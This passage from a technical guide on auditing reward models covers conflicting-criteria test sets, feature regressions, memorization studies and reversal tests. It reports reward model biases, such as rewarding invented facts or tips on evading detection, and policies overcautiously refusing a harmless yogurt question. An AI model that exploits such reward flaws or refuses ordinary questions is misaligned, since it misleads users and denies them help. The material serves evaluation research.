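The first table can reveal a more basic fault, which is that the labels contain little information about a criterion the developer cares about. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) looked for this fault in medicine in *Preferred, Not Safer*. On the MOOVE platform, clinicians compared answers from 13 language models without knowing which model had written them. They also graded answers on several criteria from −2 to +2, where a negative grade means a clinically meaningful failure. For 5,168 comparisons, the researchers could compare a clinician's choice with the same clinician's grades for both answers.

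| Criterion | Chosen answer graded lower | Chosen answer graded no higher |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 46.0% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 39.0% |
| Uncertainty management | 4.0% | 45.3% |
| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 41.5% |

The last column includes the contradictions in the column before it. Contradictions were uncommon, but 39% to 46% of the votes carried no positive signal about a given criterion. In 19.8% of the votes, the chosen answer had no advantage on any available criterion.

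Elhassan and colleagues conclude that clinicians' preferences are a poor proxy for safety, but their table also supports a milder reading. After subtracting the contradictions, 42% of votes compared answers with equal grades for harmlessness. In the remaining 58%, the clinician chose the less harmful answer about 93% of the time; the equivalent figure for accuracy is about 97%. The labels therefore do reflect the criteria when the answers differ on them. The many ties are not a flaw under a priority rule, which uses a lower criterion to decide them, but a reward model can't learn about harmlessness from them. The contradiction rates may also be too low, because a clinician who likes an answer may grade it generously on every criterion.

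The researchers then tested which features predicted the votes by fitting separate logistic regressions and comparing their McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model no better than chance and 1 for perfect prediction. Accuracy and harmlessness gave 0.551. Length, clarity and completeness, which they call surface features, gave 0.588, and refusing or referring the patient elsewhere gave 0.0002. All the features together gave 0.731. Since 0.551 and 0.588 add up to far more than 0.731, much of what the surface features predict can also be predicted from accuracy and harmlessness. Whether completeness is a surface feature is also debatable, since a missing warning in a medical answer can do harm.

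The result for length is more worrying, because winning answers were systematically longer than losing ones, yet clinicians marked about 50% of the longer answers as failing on accuracy, against 24% of the shorter ones. Harder cases may attract longer answers, so this comparison doesn't show that length causes errors. But a developer who saw length correlate positively with the labels and negatively with the intended criterion would know to test first whether the reward model had learned to prefer longer answers.

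### Which features the trained model rewards

Once a model is trained, the developer can compare its scores with the same features. Revel and colleagues did this using 160,800 preference pairs from a public Anthropic dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared two small reward models from the open-source OpenAssistant project. One was trained on three other datasets, and the other on those three plus the Anthropic pairs. GPT-4 Turbo marked each text for 19 features. Two were target features, helpfulness and harmlessness, which the training was meant to teach. The other 17 were spoiler features, such as eloquence and sentiment, which a model might pick up by accident.

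The researchers then fitted the regression

r(t) = αᵢ + Σ β_τ t(τ) + error,

where r(t) is the reward for a text t in pair i, and t(τ) is 1 if the text has feature τ and 0 if it doesn't. The constant αᵢ absorbs whatever the two texts in a pair share, including the prompt, so the coefficients reflect only how they differ. The coefficient β_τ is the feature imprint of τ: the number of points by which the reward is higher when the feature is present and the other features are the same.

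Training on the Anthropic pairs raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an answer that differed from its competitor only in being harmless would then win with probability 0.89, and one that differed only in being eloquent with probability 0.69. The training had the intended effect on harmlessness, but the model still rewarded eloquence.

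Revel and colleagues define alignment resistance as the share of pairs in the dataset on which the model scores the rejected answer higher. It was 43% for the first model and 26% for the second. This share is 100% minus the agreement score, and here it mostly measures how well the model fits data it was trained on. Comparing the two models pair by pair is more informative. Both were wrong on 18% of the pairs, and on another 8% the first model was right and the second wrong, so the extra training had reversed some correct rankings.

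Some of these errors are probably in the labels. Revel and colleagues also derived a preference from GPT-4 Turbo's marks for helpfulness and harmlessness. This preference agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that both models got right, but on only 34% of those that both got wrong. These rates cover only a minority of the data, because the marks favoured neither answer on 73% of the pairs. Some marks also changed when a different language model supplied them.

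A feature imprint can show that a model rewards safety, but not that it always puts safety ahead of helpfulness. The regression describes every model as a weighted sum, so a model that never trades safety for helpfulness and one that trades them at a fixed rate could both produce a large coefficient for harmlessness and a smaller one for helpfulness. Yes-or-no marks make the two models even harder to tell apart, because an answer with a minor omission and one with none may both count as harmless.

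### Which labels the model has to memorize

Pairs that contradict a rival rule also provide evidence that a model has learned it. A model that has learned "longer is better" can match a label favouring a short answer only by memorizing that pair or others like it. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) uses this idea to examine what reward models learn from two datasets.

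They trained 25 reward models on different subsets of each dataset, arranged so that every pair was in the training data of 20 models and missing from that of the other 5. The counterfactual memorization of a pair is

CM = TM − TG,

where TM (training memorization) is the average probability that the 20 models give to the person's actual choice, and TG (testing generalization) is the same average for the 5 models that never saw the pair. Suppose TM is 0.90 and TG is 0.35. CM is then 0.55, and whatever the models learned from the other pairs points to the wrong answer here. If TM is 0.95 and TG is 0.93, the label follows from what they learned elsewhere. Pairs with high TM and low TG are therefore good places to look for conflicts between the intended rule and a shortcut, although plain labelling errors will turn up among them too.

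The first dataset, PRISM, has about 57,900 pairs from 1,400 people in 38 countries, who rated answers from 1 to 100. At the start of each conversation, they compared up to four answers from a pool of 21 language models. The second, which the researchers call COMMUNITY, has about 137,000 pairs from 770 English-speaking users in India and the United States. One language model wrote all the answers in COMMUNITY. Verhoeven and colleagues kept each person's pairs together when splitting the data, so no model was tested on someone whose other choices it had been trained on.

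They annotated every answer with 84 features: 28 for emotion, 23 for the kind of conversational act, 16 for behaviours such as complying or refusing, 9 for length and complexity, 4 for politeness, 3 for sycophancy and 1 for how human the answer sounds. They also added the datasets' records about users and models. They then used a small neural network to predict TM, TG and CM from the differences between the two answers, and used SHAP to divide each prediction among the features. The network explained 56% of the variation in TM on PRISM and 63% on COMMUNITY. For CM, it explained 39% on PRISM and 33% on COMMUNITY.

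On PRISM, the strongest predictor of which answer won was the language model that had written it. The reward models never saw the language models' names, so they must have relied on differences in style. They ranked the 21 language models much as the users did, and on new pairs they did much worse when the answer from a generally less popular model had won. This shortcut would score well on a random held-out sample of PRISM, but it would be useless for comparing two answers from the same policy, which a reward model has to do during reinforcement learning.

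All the answers in COMMUNITY come from one model, which removes that shortcut, but the way the data was collected may have created another. The reward models did much worse on new pairs from people with no more than a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English or choice of topics, but almost all of these users had joined in a second recruitment wave aimed at less educated people. The researchers treat the wave as an artefact that the models memorized through prompts and choices. But the wave and the education level nearly coincide, so it is still possible that these users really want different answers.

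Length and compliance behaved like general rules that the models applied too widely. The models could predict the label of a pair they hadn't seen when the chosen answer was longer or more complex, but had to memorize the label when the chosen answer was shorter. On PRISM, the pairs with the highest CM had brief chosen answers, some only a single word. The models also generalized easily to pairs in which the chosen answer complied with the request, but had to memorize those in which it refused. In the invented household data the refusal usually wins, so the shortcut there would favor refusal. Developers can't assume that a bias found in someone else's data has the same direction in their own.

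The models also memorized pairs most when the user's preference was clearest, and the size of the preference was among the strongest predictors of memorization. Ideally, a reward model would learn general rules for these easy cases and memorize the difficult exceptions. On PRISM, the pattern is partly due to the training loss, which included the size of the preference, but the pattern also appeared on COMMUNITY, where the loss did not include it.

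The reward models were small, with 1 billion parameters, of which the researchers trained only about 2%. The models agreed with 63% of held-out labels on PRISM and 69% on COMMUNITY. A repeat on PRISM with a 3-billion-parameter model and fewer training runs gave strongly correlated results, but Verhoeven and colleagues draw no conclusions about models above 10 billion parameters. TG is also a noisy estimate because it relies on five held-out models per pair. They recommend holding out whole groups of users, or every answer from certain language models, when assembling a test set. A developer can do this without repeating the experiments, provided they recorded which users and language models the data came from.

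### Features that nobody listed

These methods can find only the features on the developer's list, and Revel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no systematic way to identify spoiler features. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) derives features from the answers instead. Its method converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content and style, and subtracts one embedding from the other in each pair of answers. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds its input from a few active features at a time, then learns features that represent recurring differences. A language model reads the pairs on which a feature is strongest and describes the feature in words. A logistic regression then measures how well each feature predicts the labels.

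The method separates what a dataset can measure from what its annotators prefer. If the two answers to a prompt never differ in safety, the labels cannot reveal a preference for safety, however careful the annotators are. Across seven datasets, *What's In My Human Feedback?* found that a small number of features accounted for most of the predictable signal. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, reported 5 to 10 such concepts per dataset.

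On LMArena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models, Movva and colleagues found that users tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. If the intended rule puts safety first, training on those votes would teach a reward model the opposite. When the researchers relabelled the harmful examples, safety improved by 37% without reducing general performance.

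The descriptions still need checking. Verhoeven and colleagues rebuilt the method with 32 features, about 4 of them active for each pair, and had trouble reproducing the original features whichever embedding model they used. Many of their features had nearly identical descriptions. To test each description, they had a second language model mark the same feature in a sample of 300 pairs, and they kept the description only if those marks correlated with the autoencoder's values.

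*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) compresses a preference dataset into a short list of written principles. A developer can compare this list with the written rule and look for unintended principles, which may indicate annotator biases.

Other searches examine the trained model. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses a language model to read answers with their rewards and propose features that high-scoring answers share. The method then compares versions of answers with and without each feature, keeps the features that the reward model favors and a strong language-model judge disfavors, and asks the language model for variations on them. The paper tests Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2 when the paper was written. Searching 20 topics produced 17 candidate biases, 10 of which held up on new prompts.

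Few people would have thought to look for some of the 10 biases. On questions about politics, the search began with spelling mistakes, which lowered the reward, then moved to doubled words and finally to extra spacing, which raised it. The confirmed bias was a preference for answers with three spaces between words. More seriously, when users asked for help with common unethical behaviour, the model favoured answers that described the mistakes that get people caught. Invented details about events that never happened also raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, although the judge preferred the version with such details in only 16% of comparisons.

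Wang and colleagues also found that an average across prompts can hide a bias that affects one kind of prompt. Formatting an answer as a list changed the reward by only 0.02 points across a broad mix of prompts, but by 2.30 points on requests for how-to guides. Most of the household questions are how-to requests, so a developer who relied on the broad average would miss the bias. Developers should therefore split counts and correlations by type of prompt where the data allow it.

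A language model readily produces plausible but false explanations, so any automated search needs a filter. *RewardExplainer* (2026) samples 50 pairs and generates candidate explanations for the reward model's choice in each. It keeps an explanation as a possible bias only if the reward model's choice went against a clear human preference and the explanation passed a test that edited the answers in both directions.

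### Why the data cannot identify the learned rule

Correlations in the training data show only what a model could have learned. In the invented dataset, the intended rule matches 840 of the 1,000 labels, helpfulness alone matches 842, and the weighted sum matches 851. A network trained on those labels might learn any of these rules or a mixture, depending partly on what it represented before training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared 10 leading open-weight reward models and found significant differences along several dimensions of human value, which they trace to the language models the developers started from.

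Feature imprints and counterfactual memorization come closer to showing what the model responds to because they use trained models, but they also measure only correlations. If eloquent answers in a dataset also tend to be accurate, and accuracy is not among the features, a regression will attribute the reward for accuracy to eloquence. To establish what the model responds to, a developer has to intervene, such as by editing one feature of an answer or altering the model's internal representations. A developer who trains on the same pairs from a different base model has to repeat those tests, but can reuse the list of conflict pairs because it depends only on the answers and the written rule.

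## Testing pairs on which the priorities conflict

The audit of the invented household data found 60 pairs in which one answer is safer and the other more helpful. A model that judges by helpfulness alone gets all of them wrong. A model that follows the intended rule and one that judges by safety alone both get all of them right, so the test also needs pairs on which the criteria agree or are tied to tell these two models apart.

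### Building the four cells

Each of the audit's four kinds of pair becomes a cell of the test: criteria agree, criteria conflict, safety tied and helpfulness tied.

The easiest way to fill these cells is to write several answers to each prompt, grade them and pair them up. No two of the five answers to the drain question have the same helpfulness grade, so the developer adds a sixth, "Unwarned", a copy of Full without the warning about mixing cleaning products. Suppose the grader gives Unwarned 2 for safety and 8 for helpfulness, compared with 3 and 8 for Full. The six answers make 15 pairs.

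| Cell | Pairs from the drain question |
|---|---|
| Criteria agree | Bad against each of the other five |
| Criteria conflict | Full or Risky, Short or Risky, Refusal or Risky, Short or Unwarned, Refusal or Unwarned |
| Safety tied | Full or Short, Full or Refusal, Short or Refusal, Risky or Unwarned |
| Helpfulness tied | Full or Unwarned |

These 15 tests are not independent. A model that overrates Risky will probably get all three conflict pairs containing it wrong for the same reason. Taking one or two pairs from each of many prompts is better. The cells should also be about the same size, even though conflicts make up only 6% of the household data. The developer should report each cell separately, because an average over the four could hide a failure in the conflict cell behind good results in the other three.

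Other features need balancing within each cell. If the longer answer is right in half the pairs, a preference for length cannot raise or lower the score on average. Some conflict pairs should contain no refusal, as in Short against Risky, because if the safer answer were always a refusal, a model that rewarded refusals would look exactly like one that put safety first.

### What each rule scores

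The table below gives the accuracy each rule would produce if the labels were correct and one answer were picked at random whenever the rule favored neither. The refusal row covers only pairs in which exactly one answer is a refusal. It assumes that the refusal is never the less safe answer, and that it is the less helpful one whenever the two answers are equally safe.

| Rule | Criteria agree | Criteria conflict | Safety tied | Helpfulness tied |
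|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety first, then helpfulness (intended) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Helpfulness first, then safety | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Helpfulness only | 100% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Safety only | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Any refusal wins | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Longer answer wins (length balanced) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Weighted sum | 100% | depends on the gaps | 100% | 100% |

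When two responses are equally safe, a reward model that judges only safety performs at chance because it has no basis for choosing between them. A model that simply prefers refusals does worse than chance on these pairs because it picks the less helpful response. Pairs tied on helpfulness distinguish a model that ignores safety from one that considers both criteria but puts helpfulness first.

The chance figures assume that the pairs are balanced on other features, such as length. A model that has learned only to prefer safer answers will rank equally safe ones by some other feature. If that feature is length, and the more helpful answer is longer in 80% of the cell's pairs, the model could score 80% without having learned anything about helpfulness. Wrong labels move every figure towards 50%. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect score becomes 90% and a score of zero becomes 10%.

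The helpfulness-tied cell also helps to explain failures on conflict pairs. Suppose a model picks the right answer in only 20% of conflict pairs. If it scores 58% when helpfulness is tied, it barely detects a missing warning, and the developer should first train it to recognise hazards. If it scores 97%, it reliably detects the hazard but gives more weight to helpfulness. For a clean comparison, the developer can use the same hazards in both cells, as with the missing warning in Full against Unwarned and in Short against Unwarned.

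### Why a weighted sum is the hardest rival to detect

In the table, a weighted sum matches the intended rule in three of the four cells, and it may match in the conflict cell too. Suppose the model's reward is 4s + h, where s is the safety grade and h the helpfulness grade. (The earlier examples used a weight of 3.) If the safer answer in a conflict pair leads by a points of safety and trails by b points of helpfulness, then

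reward of the safer answer − reward of the other = 4a − b.

Suppose that every conflict pair in the training data has a safety gap of 1 and a helpfulness gap of at most 3. The safer answer's reward is then higher by at least 4 − 3 = 1, so the model ranks every conflict pair correctly. It also ranks every other training pair correctly, because a weighted sum with positive weights can misrank a pair only when the criteria conflict. Its agreement accuracy is therefore 100%, both on the training data and on any held-out set with the same range of gaps. If the safety gap is still 1 but the helpfulness gap is 4, the two answers get equal rewards, and beyond 4 the less safe answer gets the higher reward.

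Training could easily arrive at this rule. Suppose a model scores answers as w_s s + w_h h, and training favours the smallest weights that put the right answer ahead by at least 1 point in every pair. A pair with tied safety and a helpfulness gap of 1 requires w_h ≥ 1. A conflict pair with a safety gap of 1 and a helpfulness gap of 3 requires w_s − 3w_h ≥ 1. The smallest weights that satisfy both conditions are w_h = 1 and w_s = 4. To follow the priority rule on every possible pair, the model would need a safety weight more than 10 times its helpfulness weight, which the data doesn't require.

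A single score can reproduce a priority rule here only because the grades come in steps. If safety and helpfulness both varied continuously, each level of safety would need its own range of scores above the ranges for all lower levels, and the number line cannot fit that many separate ranges. A scalar reward model can therefore follow such a rule only down to some smallest difference in safety. The developer has to state in the written rule how small a difference counts as a tie, then test pairs whose safety differs by that amount.

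Some developers choose weighted sums deliberately. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, train a single policy on a weighted combination of separate reward models and state the weights in the prompt, for example as 80% harmless and 20% helpful. In one example, a user asks which animals to hunt for fun. The policy lists animals when all the weight is on helpfulness, adds advice about local laws and licences when the weights are equal, and refuses when all the weight is on harmlessness. This approach is useful when users are meant to choose the trade-off, but a developer who has written a strict priority rule and then adds two reward models together has implemented the rival rule, a weighted sum, instead.

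To catch a weighted sum, the developer has to vary the stakes within the conflict cell, and then plot the share of pairs on which the model picks the safer answer against the helpfulness gap, with a separate line for each safety gap. A model that follows the priority rule gives flat lines at 100%. For 4s + h, the lines would pass through these values:

| Safety gap | Helpfulness gap 1–3 | 4 | 5–7 | 8 | 9–10 |
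|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The drop moves from a helpfulness gap of 4 to one of 8 when the safety gap doubles from 1 to 2, and at a safety gap of 3 it would come at 12, which is off the scale. This shift is good evidence of a trade-off, but a single figure for the whole cell would hide it. If 100 conflict pairs all had a safety gap of 1, with helpfulness gaps of 3 or less in 80 pairs and 5 or more in the other 20, the model would score 80%, and a tester could easily attribute the errors to noisy labels.

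Real curves will change gradually where the table changes abruptly, because the model receives text instead of grades, and going from 1 to 3 for helpfulness may be a bigger improvement than going from 7 to 9. Each point on the plot also needs enough conflict pairs, calculated the same way as for the whole cell.

Refusals can also distort the plot. For a helpfulness gap of 7 or 8, the safer answer has to be nearly useless, and the obvious choice is a refusal. A model that traded safety for helpfulness but also gave refusals extra reward could then do better at the largest gaps than at the middle ones. The developer should include safe answers that are unhelpful in other ways, such as vague advice to keep drains clean.

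### Changing the criterion and keeping the answers

Unlike the earlier tests, a reversal test keeps the answers fixed and changes the rule. The tester shows the model the same two answers twice, first with a stated criterion that favours one answer and then with one that favours the other. Properties of the answers, such as length and tone, don't change, so a model that ignores the stated criterion picks the same answer both times and is right exactly once.

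Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, built two datasets on this principle, with more than 20,000 paired examples in total. In one example, the prompt is a request for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer covers nutrition and history, and the other covers the economics of the topping. The first is better if the criterion is about verified nutritional facts, and the second is better if it is about the food industry. One dataset gives the criterion in a short sentence, while the other requires the model to infer it from a described situation, such as a student writing for a nutrition class.

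The researchers also give a reason for stating the criterion openly. Let Δ be the true difference in value between two answers and Δ̂ the model's estimate. If c is the true context and ĉ the one the model assumes, then

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|.

The first term on the right is the error the model would make if it were given the context, and the second is the effect of assuming the wrong one. Stating the criterion should remove the second term, so the remaining error shows how well the model applies a criterion it is given.

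| Model | No context | Criterion stated | Situation described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B reward model | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same model, fine-tuned on reversals | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% |

These models are now old, and GPT-4 Turbo generated the data, which was designed to make the right answer easy to see once the criterion is known. People agreed with the labels on 97% of a sample with stated criteria and 95% of a sample with situations, but the samples had only 100 examples. The design is still worth copying. On an earlier benchmark that also supplied criteria, the Mistral model scored 89.4% without them and 91.5% with them, so a high score was weak evidence that the model had used them.

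A harder version of the test showed that the models often ignored the criterion. Pitis and colleagues took 1,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena) and added an instruction to prefer bad answers. The Mistral model had agreed with 77.6% of the votes without the instruction. Reversing every choice would have lowered its agreement to 22.4%, but it still agreed with 64.8%. The fine-tuned version had scored 98.5% on reversals like those in its training data, but it agreed with 51.8% of the votes here, so it had not learned to follow criteria in general.

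*RMGAP* is a larger reversal test that pairs each set of four answers with four prompts, one matching each answer. The answers differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. In an example about armed robbery, one prompt requests a precise legal definition, and another requests an explanation for a community safety workshop for teenagers. Each prompt comes in three phrasings, so the benchmark's 1,097 sets of answers have 13,164 prompts in total.

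A model that ignores the prompt scores 50% on pairwise comparisons and 25% on picking the best of the four answers. Of the 24 reward models in *RMGAP*, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a scalar model, had the highest pairwise accuracy (69.97%). Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model prompted to rank all four answers at once, had the highest score for picking the best answer (49.27%), and Skywork's score was almost the same (49.16%).

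The two models differed more in consistency. The scalar model ranked the answers identically under all three phrasings of the criterion in 57.95% of cases. The large language model did so in only 16.34%, so rewording the criterion would often change its ranking. Consistency is little use without accuracy, because a scorer whose scores didn't depend on the prompt would be perfectly consistent.

*RMGAP* cannot show whether a model puts safety before helpfulness. Its safety prompts sound alarming but are harmless, and its filters removed standard refusals, so the right answer still depends on style. The prompts and answers are also machine-written, and humans checked only a random 20% of the sets.

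A developer can adapt the reversal test to priorities by stating the order of the criteria. On a conflict pair, Short beats Risky under "safety first, then helpfulness" but loses to it under "helpfulness first, then safety". In the other three cells, the same answer should win under both orders, so those pairs serve as controls for a model that changes its preference whenever the instructions change. It's best to count a conflict pair as passed only if the model is right under both orders. A model that ignores the instructions then scores 0%, and one that guesses scores 25%.

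This test suits generative judges and other models that take written criteria. A scalar model trained on one fixed rule may never have seen instructions that change the rule, so if its verdict doesn't reverse, that isn't evidence that it learned the wrong rule. The developer may even want the verdict to stay the same, as a safety-first verdict usually should when a user writes that they don't care about safety.

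### Conflicts that come from a faulty reward model

Harmlessness and helpfulness can appear to conflict on a pair when they don't. Lee and colleagues trained policies with two reward models, one for harmlessness and one for helpfulness. Other researchers had trained both models on HH-RLHF, the public Anthropic dataset that Revel and colleagues also studied. When the harmlessness reward had most of the weight, the policies refused questions that involved no harm, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness model rewarded these refusals, but a second harmlessness model, not used to train the policies, penalised them.

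A refusal and a plain answer about yogurt are equally safe, so the pair belongs in the safety-tied cell, where the more helpful answer should win. The harmlessness model instead scored the refusal as safer, which created a conflict with helpfulness. In the table of signatures, this behaviour matches the rule that any refusal wins.

The same two reward models ranked only 26.0% of answer pairs in the same order, whereas unrelated rankings would agree on 50%. Lee and colleagues measured this on answers from a model they had not yet optimized for either criterion. They take the disagreement as evidence that the objectives conflict, and on harmful requests they often do. But the yogurt case suggests that some of the disagreement comes from the harmlessness model favoring refusals. A developer who used these two models to sort pairs into cells would put 74% of them in the conflict cell, including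 some where both answers are safe. People, or at least a grader unrelated to the model being tested, should supply the grades.

The failure did not show up on BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful prompts on which refusing is the correct response. A safety test built only from harmful prompts would also miss it, so the test should include harmless questions with refusals among the answers. The evidence is limited because Lee and colleagues give one example and don't report how often the failure occurs, the reward models are small and built on GPT-2, and the second harmlessness model could have faults of its own. But refusing a question about yogurt makes nobody safer and is less helpful than answering it, so the refusal should score lower whichever criterion comes first.

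### Which conflicts are worth collecting

*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that leaving out conflicting pairs, which some researchers remove from training data as noise, lowered the average reward in all nine combinations of three language models and three datasets. The paper defines a pair as conflicting if at least two objectives favour different answers. The drops were clearest on PKU-SafeRLHF, which has separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness.

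Their method chooses which labels to buy. Let q be the probability that the current policy prefers the first answer, and p_k the estimated probability that the first answer is preferred under objective k. The method favours labels with a large |q − p_k|, because they should change the policy most. On a conflict pair, the policy can't agree with both objectives. If p_k is 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, q must be at least 0.35 away from one of them. Conflicts made up 50% to 60% of the pairs that the method chose on PKU-SafeRLHF, although it has no rule for selecting them.

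The method also multiplies this gap by a measure of novelty, which is low when earlier labels for the same objective have pushed the policy in the same direction. Vu and colleagues call the useful conflicts informative. Their results are about training policies. Reward models supplied the labels and most of the evaluation, so some of the conflicts could be false ones like the yogurt pair. A higher average reward across objectives also doesn't mean that a policy respects a priority rule.

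The distinction is useful in testing, but information is measured differently there. A conflict pair is informative if the rules still in contention give different verdicts on it. A correct verdict on Full against Risky, where the gap is 1 on each criterion, rules out helpfulness alone but not 4s + h. Once a model has passed 50 such pairs, another adds little, and the developer should spend the money on pairs like Short against Risky, where the helpfulness gap is 5. Whether to add conflict pairs to the training data is a separate decision, and pairs used for training can no longer serve as a test.

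### Who should label conflict pairs

The workers in the household example chose the safer answer in only 24 of the 60 conflict pairs, so their labels would be a poor standard for testing the intended rule.

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) examines how people and models settle conflicts between principles. Workers given a list of principles without a ranking must use their own discretion to rank them, and a model trained on their labels may rank them differently. A developer can check for this by comparing the model's choices with the workers' on the same conflict pairs. If workers pick the safer answer 40% of the time and the model does so 75% of the time, the model has not simply copied the workers, and neither is following a safety-first rule.

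A deeper objection is that the workers may have no settled ranking to report. Flanigan and Si (2026) argue in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that one person can hold several priorities, each with real authority, and be unable to resolve a conflict between them. Their example is a runaway trolley that will kill either the person's mother or 1,000 strangers. They distinguish this from indifference, such as when the trolley will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich.

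In their model, s⁺ is the weighted evidence for the first option, summed over the priorities that favour it, and s⁻ is the same sum for the second option. The total r = s⁺ + s⁻ measures how much is at stake, and the difference κ = s⁺ − s⁻ measures how clear the choice is. The person is indifferent if r is below a threshold τ_r. If r is above τ_r, the person is conflicted when |κ| < τ_κ r, where τ_κ is a second threshold, and has a definite preference otherwise.

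Suppose τ_r is 0.1 and τ_κ is 0.2. With evidence of 0.40 for one answer and 0.35 for the other, r is 0.75 and κ is 0.05. The person is conflicted because κ is less than 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15. With evidence of 0.05 and 0, κ is still 0.05, but r is also 0.05, which is below τ_r, so the person is indifferent. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference, so it predicts the same choice probabilities in both cases. A forced choice records either state as an ordinary preference.

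A person forced to choose between conflicting priorities may follow a habit, such as always taking the safer answer, or may choose at random. Flanigan and Si simulated learners that did not account for such behaviour and found that accuracy fell sharply on some measures and modestly on others. When the simulated people could report that they were undecided, the learner needed considerably fewer questions, even if the reports did not distinguish conflict from indifference. The simulations used simple decision problems with known features, and they don't show how often real workers are torn when they compare chatbot answers.

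Workers sometimes seem undecided only because the prompt leaves out a fact they need. Pitis and colleagues note that the right answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor. Similarly, a worker comparing Short with Risky might reasonably want to know whether the user is a plumber. The developer should add such facts to the prompt before concluding that the worker has no firm view.

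For testing, the developer can largely avoid the problem by not asking anyone which answer they prefer. One group of people grades each answer for safety, another grades it for helpfulness, and the developer applies the written rule to the grades to label the pair. The safety graders need to know the subject, since someone who doesn't know which cleaning products react will miss the hazard in Risky. They should be able to say that they can't decide or that two answers are equally safe. If two graders disagree about which answer is safer, the developer should remove the pair from the scored test and report how many pairs it removed for this reason.

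This procedure makes the labels consistent with the rule, but it can't show that the rule is good. Whoever is responsible for the rule should look at some high-stakes conflict pairs before the test. Refusal against Risky is a good pair to start with, because the strict rule ranks an answer that barely helps above a thorough answer that lacks a warning. If the people responsible can't decide, or keep choosing Risky, they may not want a strict priority rule.

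The developer might prefer a threshold, such as treating all answers with a safety grade of 2 or more as equally safe. Refusal and Risky would then tie on safety, and Risky would be the correct answer. The developer would have to re-sort the pairs into cells and work out new signatures for the rival rules. It is much better to do this before scoring the model, because nobody yet knows which version of the rule would make the model look good.

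Some concerns cannot be expressed as labels on single pairs. Flanigan and Si give the example of wanting a decision rule to spread harm proportionately across groups, which depends on what the rule does in all the other cases. Wanting the chatbot to refuse users equally often in different countries is a concern of this kind. The developer cannot express it by grading one answer to one drain question, and has to measure refusal rates over many prompts.

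## Changing one feature at a time

The two answers in a conflict pair usually differ in more than the criteria under test. Short and Risky also differ in length, tone and number of steps, and any of these could explain the model's preference. Counterfactual pairs leave fewer possible explanations because the edit is meant to change only one feature.

A tester can use such pairs to look for two faults. The score may change when an irrelevant feature changes, such as when Full's steps become a numbered list, or it may stay the same when a relevant feature changes, such as when Full loses its warning and becomes Unwarned. The tester needs both kinds of edit, because a model that gave every answer the same score would never show the first fault.

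### Flip rate and average score shift

The average score shift is the edited answer's score minus the original's, averaged over the edits. The flip rate is the share of edits that change whether the answer scores higher than a fixed third answer.

In this invented example, each household question has a better answer and a slightly worse one. The tester turns the worse answer into a numbered list without changing its wording.

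| Question | Better answer | Worse answer | Worse answer as a list | Shift | Verdict flips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked drain | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.3 | +0.7 | yes |
| Mould | 3.1 | 0.9 | 1.5 | +0.6 | no |
| Candle wax | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | +0.1 | no |
| Blown fuse | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | +0.8 | yes |
| Limescale | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.7 | −0.2 | no |

The average shift is +0.4. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.4 gives a 60% chance of winning, so the model scores the list as a modest improvement. The flip rate is 40%, and both flips turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.

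On the mould question, the list raised the score by 0.6 but did not change the ranking, because the better answer was 2.2 points ahead. A flip rate therefore depends on how close the competing answers are, and a tester comparing two models should use the same competing answers for both. The average shift can be zero if an edit raises half the scores and lowers the other half, so it helps to also report the average size of the shift, ignoring its direction (0.48 here).

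Changing a relevant feature may change the right verdict. Full should beat Short because it is equally safe and more helpful, but Short should beat Unwarned because Short is safer. A high flip rate is then desirable, as long as the flips go the right way. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026), which tests models on harmful samples and minimally edited harmless copies, therefore also reports a correct flip rate. This is the share of pairs on which both verdicts are right. If the verdict changes in 70 of 100 sets like Full, Unwarned and Short, and both verdicts are right in 60 of those 70, the model flipped the wrong way in the other 10.

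### Comparing models with people on edited answers

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features common in machine-written text and asked people to judge the same pairs. The features are length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, meaning many general claims in place of a few specific ones. The paper appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026.

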